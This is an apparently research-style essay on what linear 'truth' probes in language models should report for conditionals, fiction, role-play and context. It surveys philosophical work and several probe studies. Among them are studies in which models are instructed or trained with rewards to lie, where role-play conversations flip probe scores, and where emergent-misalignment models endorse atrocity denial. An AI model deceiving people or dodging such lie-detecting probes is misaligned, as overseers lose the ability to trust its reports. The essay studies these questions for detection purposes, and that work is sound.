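
If 1/3 is the right number, it would be convenient if the conditional meant some proposition that is true with probability 1/3. Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, proposed such a conditional proposition, whose probability equals the probability of B given A. A truth feature could then give the conditional probability by reporting how likely that proposition is to be true.

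Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, argued that no proposition can do this in general. Call the supposed proposition X. For the die, the proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P(X) = P(B given A), and that this remains so for anyone who learns something new about the die.
2. The die either landed six or didn't, so P(X) = P(X given B) × P(B) + P(X given not-B) × P(not-B).
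3. Suppose you learn B. You are now certain of a six, so you are also certain of a six given an even number. By line 1, X has probability 1, which means that P(X given B) = 1.
4. Suppose you learn not-B instead. The die may still have landed even, since 2 and 4 are possible, but it can't have landed six. By line 1, P(X given not-B) = 0.
5. Putting these into line 2 gives P(X) = 1 × 1/6 + 0 × 5/6 = 1/6.
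6. Line 1 required P(X) to be 1/3.

The same steps work for any A compatible with both B and not-B, and the answer is always P(B). The "if" part makes no difference, so philosophers call the result "triviality".

A separate result by Hájek, from 1989, doesn't involve learning anything. With a fair die, conditional probabilities take more values than the probabilities of propositions about the faces do. For example, "If the die landed on three or higher, it landed on a six" has a conditional probability of 1/4, but every set of faces has a probability that is a multiple of 1/6, so none has probability 1/4.

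### Which assumption to give up

The proof assumes that X is true or false, that X is the same proposition whatever the speaker believes, and that people conditionalize on evidence, meaning that their new probability for anything is their old probability for it given that evidence. It also assumes that line 1 still holds after they do so. Defenders of a link between conditionals and conditional probability have rejected each of these assumptions.

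Stalnaker and Bas van Fraassen allowed X to be a different proposition in different states of belief. In a simplified version of van Fraassen's construction, we roll the die until an even number comes up, counting the actual roll as the first. Let X be "the first even number is a six", which has probability 1/3, as we wanted. If you then learn that the actual roll was not a six, there is a 3/5 chance that it was odd, and if so a 1/3 chance that the next even number is a six, so X has probability 1/5. Line 4 requires 0, so we have to choose a different proposition for the new state of belief. Lewis (1986) accepted in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* that his proofs do not refute this view. But the view makes a truth feature hard to interpret. If a model's score for a sentence changed after it read another paragraph, that could be partly because the sentence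 now expressed a different proposition.

Other critics objected to the steps about learning, because "not a six" is an odd thing to be somebody's total evidence. Lewis answered by using a fixed list of reports that a person might actually receive. Suppose a friend looks under the cup and can only report "six", "four or five" or "three or lower". Each report leaves an even number possible, and the sum still comes to 1/6.

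Lewis also answered the objection that no one should ever become completely certain of their evidence. He considered people who only become more confident of a six and leave the other numbers equally likely. Equal increases in that confidence must change the probability of any fixed proposition by equal amounts. But as the probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/2 to 5/6, the probability of a six given an even number rises from 0.33 to 0.71 to 0.93. The second increase is much smaller than the first, so no fixed proposition can have these three probabilities.

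Fitelson (2019) argues in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals* that these results don't refute Adams's thesis. He thinks Lewis relied on an implausibly strong standard for when a constraint on beliefs is a requirement of rationality, one that Lewis later abandoned elsewhere. This may well save the thesis as a rule about reasonable belief, but a truth feature needs one proposition whose probability matches the conditional probability whatever the model has learned, and Fitelson's argument doesn't provide one.

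We could also keep truth conditions for "if" statements and accept that the probability that one is true can differ from the conditional probability. The two can be very different on Stalnaker's closest-world account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Edgington with 100 straws, of which 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. Someone draws one, and we consider "If the straw is longer than 10 cm, it is shorter than 15 cm". Only one of the ten longer straws is under 15 cm, so the conditional probability is 1/10. But for each of the 90 short straws, the closest world with a longer straw is one where it is 11 cm. Stalnaker's conditional is therefore true for those 90 straws and for the 11 cm straw, so its probability is 91/100.

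In the postscript to the 1986 reprint of his first paper, Lewis adopted Frank Jackson's theory, on which "if A, B" is true whenever the material conditional is true. By saying "if", the speaker also signals that they would still believe the material conditional after learning A. "Not even, or six" doesn't meet this condition, because its probability falls from 2/3 to 1/3 once you learn that the die landed even. So on Lewis's view a feature that reports truth should output 2/3, although a sensible speaker would use 1/3 to decide whether to assert the conditional. Edgington objects that there is no evidence that people believe a conditional whenever they believe the corresponding material conditional.

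Adams and Edgington give up X altogether. On Edgington's view, an indicative conditional expresses how confident the speaker is in B on the supposition that A, rather than stating a fact. Her argument doesn't need Lewis's algebra. Suppose your friend looks under the cup and tells you that the die landed on one or six. You can now be certain that if it landed even, it landed six. If the conditional's truth depended on more than the truth of its parts, some further fact would have to hold in the case where the die landed on one, perhaps that a six would have come up in the closest world with an even number. You don't know whether it would have, so you couldn't be certain of the conditional, but you are certain and should be. In Edgington's own example, knowing that John and Mary spent the evening together is enough to be sure that if John went to the party, Mary did.

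I think that is the most convincing of these arguments, because the certainty is so hard to deny.

 

Its main problem is with longer sentences that contain conditionals. If "if A, B" has no truth value, it is unclear what "Either the die is loaded or, if it landed even, it landed six" means, and Adams's logic doesn't cover such sentences.

### De Finetti's third value

Bruno de Finetti proposed a compromise in the 1930s that keeps true and false but adds a third value. He compared a conditional to a bet. If you bet that a card will be a king if it is a club, and it turns out to be a heart, the bet is off. Likewise, "if A, B" is true if A and B are both true, false if A is true and B is false, and void if A is false.

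| Die lands on | Material conditional | De Finetti's conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | true | true |
| 2 or 4 | false | false |
| 1, 3 or 5 | true | void |

The sentence about the die is true with probability 1/6, false with probability 1/3 and void with probability 1/2. *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2019) defines a sentence's assertability as the probability that it is true, given that it is true or false. That gives (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3, which is the conditional probability, as Adams's thesis says it should be. Lewis's proof doesn't apply, because assertability leaves out the void cases and so doesn't follow the averaging rule in line 2.

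A 2013 study by Baratgin and colleagues, as Égré and colleagues describe it, gives this some support. The study asked people to call conditionals "true", "false" or "neither", and de Finetti's table fitted their answers better than its rivals did. The theory has more trouble with a sentence like "If Paul is in Paris, then Paul is in France". It seems true wherever Paul is, but on de Finetti's table it is void when he is in Berlin. Égré and colleagues reply that people who call it true mean that it is as assertable as a sentence can be. If so, people's "true" labels sometimes record assertability for these conditionals, as Hájek's view implies they do for counterfactuals.

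The third value also causes trouble in logic. Suppose we call an argument valid if it never leads from premises that aren't false to a false conclusion. Then modus ponens, the step from A and "if A, B" to B, can fail on de Finetti's table. If A is itself a void conditional and B is false, "if A, B" is void, so neither premise is false but the conclusion is. A later version of the table, by Cooper and Cantwell, fixes this by giving "if A, B" the value of B when A is void.

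Logicians often write the third value as 1/2, which makes it tempting to have a feature output 0.5 for void. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) derives a different number from the bet. Suppose you pay x for a bet that returns 1 if the conditional is true, 0 if it is false, and your stake x if it is void. For a fair bet on the die, x has to equal its expected return:

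x = 1 × 1/6 + 0 × 1/3 + x × 1/2, so x = 1/3.

The value of a void conditional is therefore the conditional probability. If we used 1/2 instead, the expected value would be 5/12, which is neither the probability of truth nor the conditional probability.

### Scoring conditional forecasts

The called-off bet also provides a way to score forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability q that if the die landed even, it landed six. We roll the die many times, record each outcome as 1 for true or 0 for false, and penalise the squared difference between q and the outcome. The average penalty is smallest when q equals the average of the outcomes we count, so the best q depends on how we treat the odd rolls.

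| Treatment of odd rolls | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Void, so not scored | 1/3 |
| Scored as false | 1/6 |
| Scored as true | 2/3 |
| Scored as 1/2 | 5/12 |

Only the first row rewards the forecaster for reporting the conditional probability. The same applies to training a probe with logistic regression, because the usual loss is also smallest when the score equals the average label. A designer who follows textbook logic will label every conditional with a false antecedent "true", which pushes the probe's score towards 2/3. Leaving those conditionals out pushes it towards 1/3.

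Voiding wastes a lot of data. Of 600 rolls, only about 300 count, and if the antecedent came true 1% of the time, only about six would. It also removes any penalty when the forecaster knows the antecedent is false. Someone who has seen a three under the cup can give any number to "if it landed even, it landed six", and the score won't change.

### How language models rate conditionals

*If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025) tested whether language models follow Adams's thesis. It used 144 conditionals, set in 12 everyday situations, that psychologists had written for an earlier study of people. In some, the antecedent supports the consequent, as in "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned". In others, the antecedent counts against the consequent or is irrelevant to it, as in "If Nicole knows what a computer is, then she will get sunburned". Orth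 and colleagues asked four models for three ratings from 0 to 100: the probability of B supposing A, the probability of "if A, then B", and how acceptable the conditional is. The models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion, are now well behind the best systems.

Every model rated "if A, then B" higher when it assigned B a higher probability given A. Under Adams's thesis, the rating would rise by one point for each point of conditional probability. With no examples in the prompt and an irrelevant antecedent, it rose by 0.65 points for the larger Llama and only 0.21 for the larger Qwen. When the antecedent supported the consequent, Qwen's rate of increase was 0.35 points higher, while Llama's hardly changed. The larger Llama's ratings were therefore closer to a pure conditional probability, and the larger Qwen's depended much more on whether A was relevant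 to B.

People also give weight to relevance. "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" sounds wrong even if the TV almost certainly works, which is a problem for Adams's thesis as a description of ordinary judgement. A designer therefore has to decide whether a feature should track the conditional probability or how acceptable people find the sentence. The people in the earlier study rated a conditional's probability and acceptability alike, but when Orth and colleagues added worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models rated the probability 5 to 12 points higher than the acceptability.

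The result also depends on how one gets the number out of the model. Orth and colleagues compared the ratings with the probability each model assigned to the words of the sentence, and found correlations of only 0.07 to 0.19. Neither measure is read from the activations, so a probe could differ from both. Still, a probe's designer can't assume there is one obvious number for the model's confidence in a conditional to check the probe against.

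### Three possible specifications

Lewis's proof means that one score can't in general be both the probability that a fixed proposition is true and the conditional probability. A designer has to pick one or report more than a single score.

P(B given A) is probably the most useful single score. It matches how people reason with a die, and we can check it when A turns out to be true. It also suits contrast pairs fairly well. Ramsey noted that "if p, q" and "if p, not q" are in a sense contradictories, and their conditional probabilities in the die example, 1/3 and 2/3, sum to one as CCS requires. The probabilities of the material versions, 2/3 and 5/6, sum to 1.5. But P(B given A) has no clear value when the text has already established that A is false. Adams stipulated a value of 1 for such cases, which would give both halves of the pair a score of 1.

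Users could also mistake the score for advice. Suppose a company launches only products that it expects to sell. "If the company launches this product, it will sell" should then get a high conditional probability, because a launch would be evidence that the product is good. But forcing the company to launch the product wouldn't necessarily make it sell. Pearl's causal models are better suited to questions like this, about the effect of changing one variable.

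A feature based on de Finetti's table would report three probabilities, for true, false and void. For the die these are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A user can calculate the conditional probability of 1/3 from the first two, and the third is the chance that the conditional doesn't apply. The three numbers also separate a void conditional from a plain statement that the model is unsure about, which would get 1/2 for true, 1/2 for false and 0 for void. The usual linear probe has only one output, so reporting all three would require a different classifier and training examples labeled "void".

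On Edgington's view, "if" statements have no truth value, which most directly implies that a truth feature should give them no number. That would be a real loss, because people who plan ahead mostly want to know what will happen if they do something. The feature would also seem inconsistent. People move easily from "Either the die landed odd or it landed six", an ordinary statement with a probability of 2/3, to "If it didn't land odd, it landed six", but the feature would give a number only to the first. On Edgington's account, it would be right both times. She explains that the step is reasonable when someone has told you that one of the two is true, but not when you believe the "either" sentence only because you believe its first half.

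## Do probes report the model's own view or what holds in the context?

An "if" statement contains its own supposition, but in a story, a role-play or a long conversation, the supposition comes earlier in the text and can apply to everything after it. A designer can decide whether the score for "Frodo carried the Ring" should depend on Tolkien's story or the real world, but only experiments can show which one an existing probe's score depends on.

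### Truth in a story

Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, suggested that sentences like "Frodo carried the Ring" often have an unspoken prefix, "in such-and-such fiction". The sentence is not true without the prefix, but "In the story, Frodo carried the Ring" is an ordinary truth about a book. A feature that reports actual-world truth should therefore score the first sentence low and the second high. A feature that reports truth in context should score both high, as long as the conversation is about Tolkien.

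Lewis explained the prefix with closest worlds, as he did for counterfactuals. "In the story, A" is true if, among the worlds where someone tells the story as known fact, A holds in those most like ours. So in a detective story set in London, the Thames runs through the city even if the story never mentions it. Tolkien doesn't say whether Frodo had an even number of hairs on his feet, so the number is even in some of the closest worlds and odd in others. "In the story, the number was even" and "In the story, the number was odd" are then both false, like Lewis's verdicts on Ann's coin, and they cause the same problem when used as a contrast pair.

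Lewis also gave a second version, which measures closeness from the beliefs of the community that produced the story. In a medieval tale that never mentions astronomy, the Earth goes round the Sun on the first version, because it does in our world, but the Sun goes round the Earth on the second, because the storyteller's community thought so. A designer who chooses truth in context therefore still has to decide whether to fill in what the context leaves out with real-world facts or with the community's beliefs. Badura and Berto, in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, extend the second version to stories that contradict themselves, which no possible world can match. They add impossible worlds and treat truth in fiction as a make-believe revision of one's beliefs, which is close to how the Ramsey test evaluates conditionals.

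Stalnaker drew a related distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to treat it as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer can accept in court that her client is innocent while doubting it. Her acceptance ends with the trial, but what she believes also affects her other decisions, such as whether to lend him her car. Similarly, a model that plays Charles Darwin might accept Victorian physics for one conversation. Researchers who apply a probe only during that conversation can't tell acceptance from belief.

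A probe's score could follow at least four things: the model's own view, what is true in the context, the view of the character the model is playing, or the answer the instructions call for. These can differ from one another, and which ones differ depends on the situation.

| What the model reads | Own view | Truth in context | Character's view | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Suppose that Paris is in Italy", then "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy" | false | true | no character | true |
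| An instruction to answer incorrectly, then "Tokyo is in Japan" | true | true | true | false |
| An instruction to play Darwin, then "The aether transmits light" | false | false | true | true |

The second row has "true" under the character's view because a liar still knows the facts. In the third row, the aether is a substance that physicists once thought carried light. Darwin lived in our world, which has no aether, but a character can be wrong about his own world.

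### Premises that the text affirms or denies

The simplest kind of context is a plain premise. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) used school science questions, such as whether New York's shortest period of daylight comes in December or June. The prompt first presents as correct the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. It then presents one answer, say June, as correct, and a probe scores that claim. In other versions, they called the premises incorrect, swapped them for unrelated ones, replaced their letters with random characters, or left them out.

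When a prompt labels the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere "incorrect", the model could sensibly respond in two ways. It could accept the label and reason as if New York were not in the northern hemisphere, which removes or reverses the case for December. Or it could rely on its own view of where New York is, in which case the label should have no effect.

Schouten and colleagues measure how far a probe departs from each policy. Let a be the score for an answer without premises, b the score after the affirmed premises and c the score after the denied ones. The normal effect of the premises is b − a. The two errors are

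at-its-word error = (c − a) / (b − a), or 0 if this is negative

own-view error = |c − b| / |b − a|

If affirming the premises raises a score from 0.5 to 0.8 and denying them raises it to 0.6, the at-its-word error is 0.33 and the own-view error is 0.67. The two errors add up to at least 1 for any one item, so no probe can get zero on both.

They used a second set of items about pictures the model never sees. In one item, the premise is that the sentence "Four children are playing in some water" describes the picture correctly, and the probe scores the claim that the children are wet. The table shows errors for logistic-regression probes on Llama-2-7b, a small, old model, at the layer where each probe was most accurate. The columns for random and unrelated premises give the change in score as a multiple of the change the real premises cause.

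| Items | Training data for the probe | Random characters | Unrelated premises | At-its-word error | Own-view error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | without premises | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Science | with premises | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Pictures | without premises | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| Pictures | with premises | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

On the science questions, the probes came much closer to scoring answers by what the text said. The probe trained without premises gave an average score of 0.78 to answers that the affirmed premises supported and 0.24 to answers that they contradicted. When the text called the premises incorrect, these averages moved to 0.59 and 0.41. The gap shrank from 0.54 to 0.18, although it would have stayed the same if the model had relied on its own knowledge of geography. So even a probe trained on questions without context responds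 to context when it is present.

Much of that response isn't reasoning, though, since a string of random characters moved the same probe's score about as much as the real premises did. Including premises in the training data roughly halved this effect but left it large. So if a probe's score changes when text is added, that is weak evidence that the model has drawn an inference from the text.

A low own-view error is evidence that a probe reports the model's own view only where the model could know whether the premise is true. In the last row, the model has no access to the picture, so it can't have a view of its own about whether four children are playing in it. Denying the premise made little difference there, probably because the probe responded mainly to the words about children and water and hardly to the word "incorrect".

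Schouten and colleagues also looked for a layer where a probe was accurate but ignored the premises, since such a probe might report the model's opinion independently of context. There didn't seem to be one. In OLMo-7B, the later layers of the version trained to follow instructions had a stronger tendency than those of the other version to treat earlier assertions as true, even against the model's own evaluation. In Llama-2-13b, shifting the activations of an affirmed premise towards "false" along the truth direction lowered the scores of answers that the premise supported, by around ten percentage points at most. The model seems to use this direction, at least in part, to work out what follows from what it has read. The results are noisy, but together they suggest that probes report what holds in the context more than the model's own view.

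Whether a probe should follow the context depends on what it is used for. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* distinguishes factual correctness from grounding in a given passage, and notes that following a false passage is acceptable when the goal is grounding but not when it is factual correctness. A tool that checks summaries against documents needs a probe that follows the document, but the same probe would be a poor way to check whether the document is true.

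### How context turns the truth vector

A probe could also go wrong because the direction it relies on moves. *How Context Shapes Truth* measures this for single statements. The model receives an instruction to support or refute a statement, with or without a relevant passage. Subtracting the activations for the false completion from those for the true one gives a truth vector, v. The angle θ between the vector with context and the vector without it follows from

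cos θ = (v_with · v_without) / (|v_with| |v_without|).

An angle of 0° means that the passage did not change the direction, and 90° means that the two directions are orthogonal. In all four models tested, which had at most 12 billion parameters, the angle began near 90° in the early layers. It dropped sharply in the middle layers (to its lowest point around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B), then levelled off or rose again, and never reached zero. The passage also tended to push the activations for true and false completions further apart, though less consistently in the last layer of some models.

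Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. In Llama's last layer, a contradicting passage turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of random text did. An agreeing passage turned it only slightly further than some kinds of random text, and less far than others. So Llama responds differently to text that contradicts its training than to text that is just irrelevant.

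The angle can't show whether the model follows the document or what it has learned when the two conflict. For a true statement, the truth vector is the difference between being about to support it and being about to refute it, and for a false statement the sign is reversed. If every statement had been labelled wrongly, both of its vectors would flip and the angle between them would stay the same. These measurements are therefore as consistent with the expected-answer reading as with any other. They are still a reason for caution about probes fitted without context, which may use the wrong direction once a document is present, especially in the early layers or when the document contradicts what the model has learned.

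### When the instructions ask for a wrong answer

An instruction to lie changes what the model should say without changing the facts, so it is a good way to isolate the expected answer. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements "True" or "False" after a neutral instruction, an instruction to be honest, or an instruction to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct label 97% of the time after the neutral instruction and 10% of the time after the deceptive one. Accuracy fell less for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, from 98% to 60%, and for Mistral-7B, from 96% to 92%.

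Long and colleagues then trained probes on the activations just before the answer to predict the label the model had been told to produce. The probes did well under all three instructions, with the best results near layer 14 in the smaller Llama. The researchers conclude that the factual information is still present when the model is told to lie, and that later layers switch the output.

That may be right, but the probe results don't establish it. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction. When a model obeys the deceptive instruction, its answer is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing a correct prediction of the answer gives the truth. The success of all three probes shows that the activations contain this information under each instruction, but not whether one direction means "true" under all three. Since the training labels were the answers the model was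 instructed to give, the most direct interpretation is that the probes learned to predict those answers.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how easily we can confuse the truth with the answer a model is required to give. In a small game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell the ally the truth and the rival the opposite, using a letter code that changes each time so that no letter always means 1. If we train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the required answer, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

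Conversations with rivals separate the truth from the required answer, because the required answer is always the opposite of the true bit. A probe's AUROCs for the two must therefore add up to 1. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, the ally-trained probe then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, and so 0.994 for the required answer. Another probe, trained on both allies and rivals with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations still encoded the truth, although someone who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that the model had erased it.

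The comparison isn't quite fair, since the second probe had about twice as many training examples and had seen labelled conversations with rivals. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than an opinion. In versions where the models had to infer the bit, none that Jayabahu tested lied reliably.

The ally-trained probe doesn't always follow the required answer. In several of the models that lied to rivals, it tracked the truth perfectly at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones, which fits Long and colleagues' idea of a late switch. It also did well on two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other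 0.986. Accuracy on honest answers, the measure reported for most published probes, can't distinguish between two such probes.

Ying and colleagues built a dataset on the same principle. In it, the model pretends to be a dishonest person, so true statements are the unexpected ones.

### Roles in a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) began with a children's game. They fitted a probe to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using yes-or-no questions about basic science. The probe scores the activations while the model reads its own "Yes" or "No". For each question, they subtracted the wrong answer's score from the right answer's, then added up the differences to get a margin. The margin is positive if right answers score higher on average and negative if wrong answers do.

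Then they told the model it was opposite day and it should reverse all its answers. After a couple of sample exchanges, including one where the model says the Earth is about a million times larger than the Sun, the margin became negative. The model's own accuracy fell from 99% to 12%. A probe for ethical answers, fitted in the same way, also reversed. The instruction didn't change which answers were true or ethical, so these probes were following the expected answer.

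Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, with the real facts as labels. Jayabahu used the same remedy. Lampinen's new probe still tracked the real facts on opposite day. The team then applied it to two longer conversations, written by other people or models and replayed as if Gemma had taken part. In one, a user leads the model to make claims about its own consciousness. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

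The probe's margin on general science questions stayed roughly the same through both conversations, but on questions about the topic of each conversation it became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90% | 87% | 63% |
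| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

The "correct" answer is debatable for questions like whether the model has subjective experiences. Lampinen and colleagues included the chakras conversation partly because its answers should be less ambiguous, and the reversal was just as clear there.

Two further tests count against the idea that the conversation changed the model's mind. In the first, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the probe's scores swing back and forth depending on which side is speaking. It would be strange for a model's beliefs to reverse with every change of speaker. In the second, a user at the end of the chakras conversation says that it was an evaluation and asks for a review, and the model criticises its earlier answers. That single exchange moves the scores a long way back towards the correct answers,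 though not past zero. Lampinen and colleagues take the results to mean that the activations reorganise to fit the role the model is playing.

Stories changed the scores much less than the conversations did. After the model appeared to write a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the scores for questions about the story's subject hardly moved. They moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model also called Gemma. The result for the Sun story seems to be evidence against the view that probes report what holds in the context, since the civilisation exists in that story.

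I think it counts against only a crude version of truth in context. Once the story is over, a user who asks whether anyone lives in the Sun is probably asking about the real Sun, and the unspoken "in the story" no longer applies. In the chakras conversation, the model is still making the claims in its own voice. *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (Lewis, 1983) treats the telling as part of the story, in which the storyteller purports to pass on truths he knows. On that view, a question to the "god" of the chakras conversation is still inside the fiction, while a question after a finished story is outside it. A better test would be to ask the same question with and without "in the story" in front of it and check whether the scores differ.

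It is also hard to rule out that the probe tracks the expected answer. Training on opposite day teaches a probe to handle one way the required answer can differ from the truth, and a long role-play is a different way. The model's answers changed along with the probe's scores, so a feature that tracked what the model was about to defend would have behaved similarly. The conversations therefore support reading the probe as tracking either the role's view or the expected answer, and they are evidence against treating it as a context-free report of what the model thinks.

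CCS did no better. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that were at least 90% accurate on the general questions without a conversation. After a long conversation, many of these scored below chance even on general science. The effect was almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, clear in the 12-billion-parameter one, and strongest in the 27-billion-parameter one, so larger models don't seem to outgrow it. However, Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and don't know what mechanism produces the reversal.

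Pushing the activations before an answer in the direction that normally makes the model say "yes" made it more likely to say "no" to questions about chakras after the chakras conversation. For the consciousness questions, the same push had similar effects with and without the conversation. So a direction that works as intended in one long conversation may have the opposite effect in another.

### Playing a historical character

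Testing a role is hard because it is often unclear what the character believes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) deals with this by using historical figures. We know fairly well what educated people thought in 1882, and a modern model has learned where they were wrong. The paper compares two kinds of false statement for each of 15 characters, ten of them real people and five general types from an era. Era-believed statements are ones the character would have accepted, such as a claim about the aether for Darwin. Era-false statements are on similar topics, but the character would have rejected them, as Darwin would have rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth.

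The statements believed in the character's era and the other statements are all false today, so a probe that reports the model's own view should give both kinds a low score. If a probe follows the character's view, role-play should raise the scores of the statements believed in that era more than the scores of the others. Sturgeon and colleagues scored the statements with probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's plain facts. They rescaled the scores so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

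They made Llama 3.3 70B adopt the characters in several ways. The lightest was a prompt describing the character, and another was a list of biographical questions and answers. They also trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. The most extensive method, Open Character Training, starts from a written description of the character's outlook. The model is trained to prefer answers that fit the description, and then trained on reflections about itself written in character.

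The comparison models had emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on data such as bad medical advice makes a model harmful across many topics. These models tend to endorse claims such as denials of historical atrocities.

Ordinary training on a character's answers produced a model that played Darwin convincingly, but its scores for statements believed in his era rose by only 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1. In the misaligned models based on the same Llama, scores for false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested how firmly the models held their false claims. After a model asserted a claim, they replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" and recorded whether it kept to the claim. They separately tested whether it reasoned from the claim when answering a related question.

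| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Defends the false claim | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| On a character's answers | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% |

When a statement is true today and was accepted in the character's era, the model with ordinary character training defended it 65% of the time, so it wasn't backing down from everything. It also stayed in the role. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model asserts as Darwin that the aether carries light. When the user objects, it says that it is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. This looks like acceptance in Stalnaker's sense, which lasts while the role-play requires it and ends when somebody asks seriously. A sceptic could reply that the real Darwin might have been just as modest about physics, so some of the backing down may be good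 acting.

For prompting and ordinary character training, the evidence mostly suggests that probes report the model's own view. Scores did shift slightly towards the character's beliefs, since they fell less for era-believed statements than for era-false ones under every method. A probe's score also weakly predicted which statements the model would defend. The model defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above.

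Open Character Training went further, raising the probe scores of era-believed statements by 0.20 relative to era-false ones at layer 56. The shift was in the same direction for all 15 characters. At layer 30 the difference was 0.12, but the probes are less trustworthy there because probes trained on plain text failed to separate true from false in chat format. The model also became 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original to deny modern truths.

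Sturgeon and colleagues see this as the point where role-play begins to turn into a different worldview. It is hard to be sure, because they tested the model with the character's prompt still in place. The model's own view is the credence it relies on across contexts, and a role set by the prompt could produce the same numbers. Repeating the tests without the prompt would help. If the model still treated the aether as real when it wasn't prompted to play Darwin, it would be much more natural to say that its own view had changed.

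The size of the scores raises another doubt. After ordinary character training, era-believed falsehoods scored 0.43 on average, compared with 0.86 for truths that the character also accepted. Training had raised the falsehoods' average by only 0.05, from about 0.38, which was already well above the score of the average false statement. A claim that educated people once believed is more plausible than a random falsehood, and a model's pretraining data contains many respectful accounts of it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood. But they found that the direction separating era-believed from era-false statements was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so the probe wasn't simply detecting what the character would say.

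Sturgeon and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Lampinen and colleagues, who found that role-play could completely reverse a probe's scores. Several differences between the experiments might explain this. Lampinen and colleagues tested Gemma after it had made strange claims for several turns, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues mostly gave Llama a description of a character and then a bare statement. Lampinen and colleagues also scored the model's own "Yes" or "No", while Sturgeon and colleagues scored a statement in the user's message. The second difference probably matters less, because moving the statements to the model's side of the conversation didn't significantly change Sturgeon and colleagues' results. The scores may shift because the model has already defended a claim, but testing this would require both kinds of role-play on the same model with the same probe.

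It would also require an independent measure of the model's own view. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) proposes "default belief", which is what the model consistently says as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers establish it by asking each question five times before the role-play begins, then check whether probes can recover the default answer while the model plays a character who denies the facts. This gives a definite target, but they discard every question the assistant gets wrong, so the default belief is also the true answer on every remaining question. A probe that passes could be tracking either one. Separating them would require questions on which the assistant is consistently mistaken, such as questions about a popular misconception it picked up in training.

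## Do facts, fiction and invented statements share one truth direction?

A role or a long conversation can change a probe's score for the same sentence. The score may also depend on the kind of sentence. "Paris is the capital of France", "A triangle has three sides" and "Peter Pan can fly" are all true in some sense, but the first is a fact about France, the second is true by definition and the third is true in a play. If a model represents all three kinds of truth along one direction, a probe trained on capitals might give sensible scores for stories, and it could perhaps be extended to counterfactuals. If each kind has its own direction, a probe's scores mean little outside the kind it was trained on.

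### Five kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write true claims of every kind except the ethical one and turn them into false ones, then removed poor or ambiguous results by hand. This gave about 600 true and 600 false claims of each kind.

| Kind | Labelled true | Labelled false |
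|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides and three angles. | A triangle has four sides and four angles. |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France. | Berlin is the capital of France. |
| Logical | 99 < 100. | 99 < 90. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |

Each claim appeared as the model's reply to a user who had asked for a fact. The ethical set has 4,000 short descriptions of actions, each followed by "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". The reply that matches common moral opinion counts as correct.

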